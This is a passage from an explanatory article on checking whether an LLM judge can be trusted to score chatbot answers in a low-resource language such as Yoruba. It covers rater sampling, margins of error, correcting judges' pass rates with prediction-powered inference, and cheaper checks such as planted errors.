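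The survey covers one archive up to November 2025, so these shares are only a rough guide to the whole field. Doğruöz and colleagues end with a checklist for authors. It covers which languages people did and didn't check the judge in, how uncertain the results are in each language, who the raters were, and whether a simpler metric would have done as well. It sets no minimum number of ratings or level of agreement, so a team has to work those out from its own needs.

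### The decision and the sample

The Yoruba team should first write down how it will use the scores and which mistake would do the most harm. If it wants to block bad answers, it should measure the share of bad answers that the judge passes. If it wants to choose between two chatbots, it should check whether the judge's mistakes favour one of them. It should also decide in advance what result would make it reject the judge, for example if more than 15% of bad answers pass, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

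The check should use real answers, preferably to questions that Yoruba speakers wrote. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, showed how translated questions can distort a comparison. They took 250 prompts written by people in five languages and translated each into another language and back. Two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B, answered both versions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The gap between the models' win rates was 0.18 on the original prompts. It grew by an average of 0.02 on prompts translated by Google Translate and 0.14 on those translated by a larger Aya model.

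When no Yoruba questions exist, translating questions from another language is still an option. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* describes test sets translated into 198 languages and concludes that translation is "not yet a fully reliable" way to evaluate multilingual models. A Yoruba speaker should correct the translated questions before they are used.

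A random sample shows how the judge does on typical answers, but it may contain few bad ones. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are bad, 200 random answers will include only about 20 bad ones. The team can add more answers that are likely to be bad, as long as it records how it chose them and adjusts for this later. It shouldn't find them just by looking for low scores from the judge, because those are the bad answers the judge already catches. Each answer should respond to a different question. Two hundred answers to 20 questions are less informative than 200 answers to 200 questions, because the judge tends to make similar mistakes on answers to the same question.

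To compare two chatbots, the team should give both the same questions. Using six sets of human-rated translations, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculated in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that giving two systems different texts raised the variance of the estimated gap between the systems by 16% to 181%.

### Raters and their agreement

The raters should be native speakers who read and write the kind of Yoruba that the chatbot's users write. "80% agreement with humans" means agreement with a few particular people, so the team should record the raters' dialect, education, knowledge of the subject, pay and any connection to the project. The team should also hide the judge's verdicts from the raters, which the safety institutes didn't do in their chatbot exercise.

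Asking raters separate questions works better than asking for one overall grade. The questions can cover whether the answer is true, whether it does what the user wanted, and whether a Yoruba speaker would write it that way. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a similar change in translation research, from single scores towards marking specific errors. More detailed schemes tire raters more, so a small team should probably keep to three or four questions.

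A practice round of about 30 answers will show where the guidelines are unclear. The raters discuss their disagreements, the team rewrites the guidelines, and the raters then work alone. Giving each rater a few of the same answers twice will show whether they are consistent.

The team should measure how well the raters agree with one another before evaluating the judge. If two careful Yoruba speakers agree on 75% of answers, a judge that agrees with each of them 75% of the time is doing as well as a third speaker would. With three raters, a fair test is to leave each one out in turn and compare both that rater and the judge with the other two. If the judge's average agreement is about the same as the raters', replacing a rater with the judge would change little.

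### How many answers to rate

If the judge and the raters agree on a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

When measured agreement is 80%, the margin of error is about ±11 points with 50 answers, ±5.5 with 200 and ±2.8 with 800, so halving it takes four times as many answers. With 50 answers, true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, which is too wide a range to tell a poor evaluator from an excellent one.

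Comparisons between languages are even less certain. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 80% of 200 English answers and 72% of 200 Yoruba answers. The difference is 8 points, with a margin of error of ±8.3 points, so the judge may be no worse in Yoruba.

The margin of error on the judge's false-pass rate, the share of bad answers it passes, depends only on how many bad answers the sample contains. If 60 of the 200 answers are bad and the judge passes 24 of them, its false-pass rate is 40%, with a margin of ±12 points. Narrowing the margin to ±5.5 points would take about 300 bad answers.

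More answers are also needed when the competing systems are close in quality. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B in 23 languages, again with GPT-4o as the judge. In Hebrew, the gap between their win rates was 0.93, and a handful of prompts showed that Aya was ahead. In Chinese, 300 prompts were not enough to show which model was ahead. Translation researchers usually need about 1,500 source texts to rank close systems, but most of the multilingual benchmarks that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language.

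A team that tests many languages should use a stricter significance level for each one. At the usual 5% level, a team that tests 20 languages should expect about one false alarm even if the judge is equally good in all of them.

Results should always be broken down by language, because an average over all the languages can hide poor agreement in one of them. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three automatic judges decided whether models had complied with requests to write misinformation. They agreed with people on more than 85% of responses in most languages, but their agreement was markedly lower and more variable in Igbo.

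### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a usable average if the team knows how often it makes them. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable in both English and Yoruba, and that the judge passes 95% of the acceptable answers in each language. It also wrongly passes 10% of the bad English answers and 40% of the bad Yoruba ones. The measured pass rates are then

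$$\text{English: } 0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 69.5\%$$

$$\text{Yoruba: } 0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 78.5\%$$

The chatbot appears to be 9 points better in Yoruba than in English, although it is equally good in both. The English figure is nearly right only because the judge wrongly fails about as many English answers (3.5% of the total) as it wrongly passes (3%).

If $p$ is the measured pass rate, $t$ the share of good answers that pass and $f$ the share of bad answers that pass, the true share of acceptable answers is

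$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

For Yoruba, the formula gives (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges.

The error rates have to come from Yoruba answers. If the team used the English rates, it would get (0.785 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 80.6%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 78.5%.

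Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger in using a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct another model's results. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, $t - f$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In the worst case, using the same error rates across models led to a confident finding that the better model was worse. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but the same arithmetic applies.

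The correction also makes the result less certain. If the team collects verdicts on $n$ answers and measures the error rates on $m_1$ good answers and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

Dividing by $(t-f)^2$ magnifies every source of error. In the example, $t - f$ is 0.85 in English and 0.55 in Yoruba. If $t - f$ were zero, the judge would pass good and bad answers equally often, and no formula could recover the true share of good answers from its verdicts.

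The team could also ignore the judge and use only the human ratings. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1 Mini already met it. A judge that misses this standard in English is unlikely to meet it in Yoruba.

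### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, prediction-powered inference, needs no error rates. The team takes the judge's average on the unrated answers, $J_u$. It then adds the average gap between people and the judge on the rated answers, where people average $H_r$ and the judge averages $J_r$:

$$\hat\theta = J_u + (H_r - J_r)$$

This works for grades as well as for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the judge's average grade over several thousand Yoruba answers is 4.3. On 200 other answers, the judge averages 4.2 and Yoruba speakers average 3.4, a difference of 0.8. The corrected estimate is 4.3 − 0.8 = 3.5. The per-language offsets that Zhou and colleagues proposed can't make this correction, because they only compare an evaluator's scores in one language with its scores in others.

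A tuned version multiplies the judge's scores by a number $\lambda$, which is smaller when the judge is less informative:

$$\hat\theta = H_r + \lambda\,(J_u - J_r)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the average human rating, so a useless judge does no harm if the team chooses $\lambda$ well. Gao and colleagues show that, when there are many more judge scores than human ratings, using the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation between its scores and people's. They derive this for the gap between two systems, but it also holds for a single average.

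The table shows the 95% margin of error for the share of acceptable answers in the example, calculated with these formulas. People rate 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge scores an unlimited number.

| Method | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Correction with error rates | ±4.0 | ±8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 | ±5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±3.4 | ±5.0 |

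In the Yoruba example, correcting with error rates is worse than ignoring the judge, but prediction-powered inference still helps. It uses the judge to reduce the number of ratings needed by about 38%, so 200 ratings give the same precision as about 320 without the judge. In English, the reduction is about 72%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than correcting with error rates.

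Gao and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on their six sets of translations. When they relied on a prompted judge alone, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, and they were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a version that divides the outputs into groups before correcting the judge's scores. It narrowed the intervals further on Seahorse, a set of multilingual summaries.

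Most of the languages in Gao and colleagues' data have plenty of text, and the one with the least is probably Ukrainian. But their statistical method doesn't depend on the language, so it should work in Yoruba if the ratings are sound and the rated answers are a random sample.

The random sample is essential to this correction. Suppose the team instead rated 100 good Yoruba answers and 100 bad ones. The judge would pass 67.5% of them and people 50%, so the correction would be −17.5 points and the estimate 61% instead of 70%. The formula with error rates would still give 70%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. A team that adds bad answers can use that formula or weight the ratings to match the real mix of good and bad answers.

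Very small samples are also risky. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that the standard prediction-powered test could report false differences too often when there were few ratings. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences between two systems many times and checks how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

### When to repeat the check

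When the judge model or its prompt changes, the team can run the new version on the answers people have already rated. This needs no new ratings, so it is worth doing every time. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the same prompt change could make one judge stricter and another more lenient, so a prompt that worked with the old judge may not suit the new one.

A new version of the chatbot takes more work, because the old answers no longer represent what users see. Fiedler's results show that a judge can grade one model's answers much better than another's. The team therefore needs new ratings, and 50 would be enough to detect a large change.

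To make these comparisons possible, the team should save the exact prompt, the model version, the answers and every individual rating. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend publishing all of this so that others can reproduce the results. It would be sensible, though, to keep some of the rated answers private, because future judges may be trained on anything published.

### Checks that need few or no raters

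Several cheaper checks can show that a judge is bad before anyone pays for ratings. None of them can show that it is good.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Known faults that the judge overlooks | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Parallel text | Verdicts that change with the language | Mistakes the judge makes in every language |
| Translating back into English | Lost or altered meaning | Unnatural wording, and errors that the translator repairs |
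| Several judges | Answers on which the judges disagree | Mistakes that all the judges share |

For a planted-error test, the team starts with about 50 Yoruba answers that a speaker has written or approved. It copies each answer, adds one deliberate error to the copy, and has the judge score the original and the copy separately. The result is the share of pairs in which the copy scores lower. Scoring the unchanged originals a second time shows how often a score falls by chance.

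Someone who doesn't read Yoruba can plant some of the faults, such as changing a figure, deleting the second half of an answer, or substituting an answer to a different question. Planting the same faults in English gives a baseline. If the judge detects 45 of 50 in English but only 28 of 50 in Yoruba, it is clearly worse in Yoruba.

To test whether an evaluator notices language errors in Yoruba, a Yoruba writer needs to create examples that contain them. The writer might put ọkọ (husband) where the sentence needs ọkọ̀ (vehicle), or translate an English idiom word for word. Writing fifty examples could take a day or two, and nobody has to rate them because the correct verdict is known in advance. Translation researchers call such collections challenge sets and have long used them to test both translation systems and metrics.

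The team should check that each planted fault is really a fault. The program that Hada and colleagues used to shuffle words may have left their Chinese and Japanese texts almost intact. Removing the tone marks from a Yoruba text doesn't always create a fault, because many people leave them out of everyday messages.

Planted faults are usually more obvious than a chatbot's own mistakes, so a test that uses them probably overstates how well the judge catches real errors. If the judge misses 20% of the planted faults, its false-pass rate on real answers is probably higher, and the team shouldn't use the 20% figure in the correction formula.

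A test with parallel text should also include some wrong answers, since a judge that passes everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 40% of bad Yoruba answers. All three would pass the same bad answer only 6.4% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 40% of the time if their mistakes were identical. Judges from the same family are especially likely to make the same mistakes. When Mehrabi and colleagues varied the prompt, the average scores of their two Qwen judges had a correlation of 0.82, whereas Gemma's had almost no correlation with Aya's or with either Qwen judge's. The judges on a panel should therefore come from different developers.

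The best judge may also vary by language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four judges with users' votes from Chatbot Arena in 18 languages other than English. GPT-4o and Command A each agreed best with users in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse in one. Overall agreement was low for all four, between 0.20 and 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With only 200 comparisons per language, some judges probably came first by chance.

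A panel of judges is most useful for deciding which answers people should read. Answers the judges disagree on are good candidates, but they aren't a random sample, so the team can't use them alone to estimate the chatbot's overall quality.

Doğruöz and colleagues also recommend simple metrics such as chrF when reference answers exist, partly because they can reveal text in the wrong variety of a language. Language-detection software can do some of this checking without reference answers, and would have flagged the English replies to Telugu prompts in the safety institutes' tests.

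### When raters are scarce or disagree

For some languages, the team may find only one person with the time and skill to rate answers. That person can rate 30 of the answers again two weeks later to show how consistent their ratings are. Even then, the team can't tell the judge's mistakes from the rater's habits, so it should report that it had only one rater.

A small sample can be enough to reject a judge, even if it can't show that one is reliable. If the team needs 85% agreement and the judge agrees with the rater on 30 of 50 answers, its agreement is 60%, with a margin of ±14 points, which is clearly too low. If it agrees on 45 of 50, the result is encouraging, but its true agreement could still be below 85%.

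The rater should also describe what is wrong with the bad answers. For example, a note that the chatbot addresses elders too casually is more useful than another grade, because the team can add that fault to its planted-error test and prompt the judge to check for it.

Doğruöz and colleagues criticise the use of language models to check human work, which researchers have already tried with translations into African languages. If the team checks the rater against a model and drops the ratings that disagree with the model's, the remaining ratings will agree better with similar models, and the judge will look more reliable than it is.

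Raters disagree for different reasons. Asking them to judge the same item twice can expose carelessness, and discussion can clear up vague guidelines. Other disagreements reflect real differences between speakers, and forcing raters to agree would hide them. In Chatbot Arena's data from 2024, users chose a tie in 27% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the language. Kreutzer and colleagues think this may reflect genuine uncertainty, or a format that can't capture small differences. Raters should be allowed to call two answers equal.

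Throwing out the answers that raters disagree about makes the judge look better, because those are usually the hard ones. Wang and colleagues lost more than half of their Igbo translations this way. A better approach is to keep every answer and report the judge's accuracy separately for the answers all raters agreed on and the ones they disagreed on.

Dialect is a common source of disagreement between raters. Doğruöz and colleagues cite evidence that people judge text differently when they don't know the dialect it is written in. A rater from Lagos might mark down a phrase that is ordinary in Ekiti, a state with its own dialect of Yoruba. If the chatbot serves both places, the team needs raters from both and should report each group's results separately. A model used as a judge can have the same bias, as Mistral 7B apparently did when it preferred standard Arabic to Egyptian.

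Cultural knowledge needs its own check, because a model can process a language well but lack the knowledge needed to judge an answer. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4 agreed with people much less on cultural questions than on health and finance. Judges also differ in their strengths. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a study of Turkish test questions in which GPT-4o was better at assessing grammar and technical terms, while Llama 3.3 70B was better at assessing correctness and cultural knowledge. Native speakers can also lack relevant knowledge, such as the current malaria guidelines, so medical answers in Yoruba need to be checked by a Yoruba-speaking health worker or against a reference answer from one.

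If the team can't find anyone who reads the language, it should rely on the judge only where it can check the result another way. For example, it could ask the chatbot questions with short factual answers and compare the replies with official figures. It can still run the judge on open-ended answers to look for obvious failures, but it shouldn't publish the average score as a measure of quality or train the chatbot on the scores.
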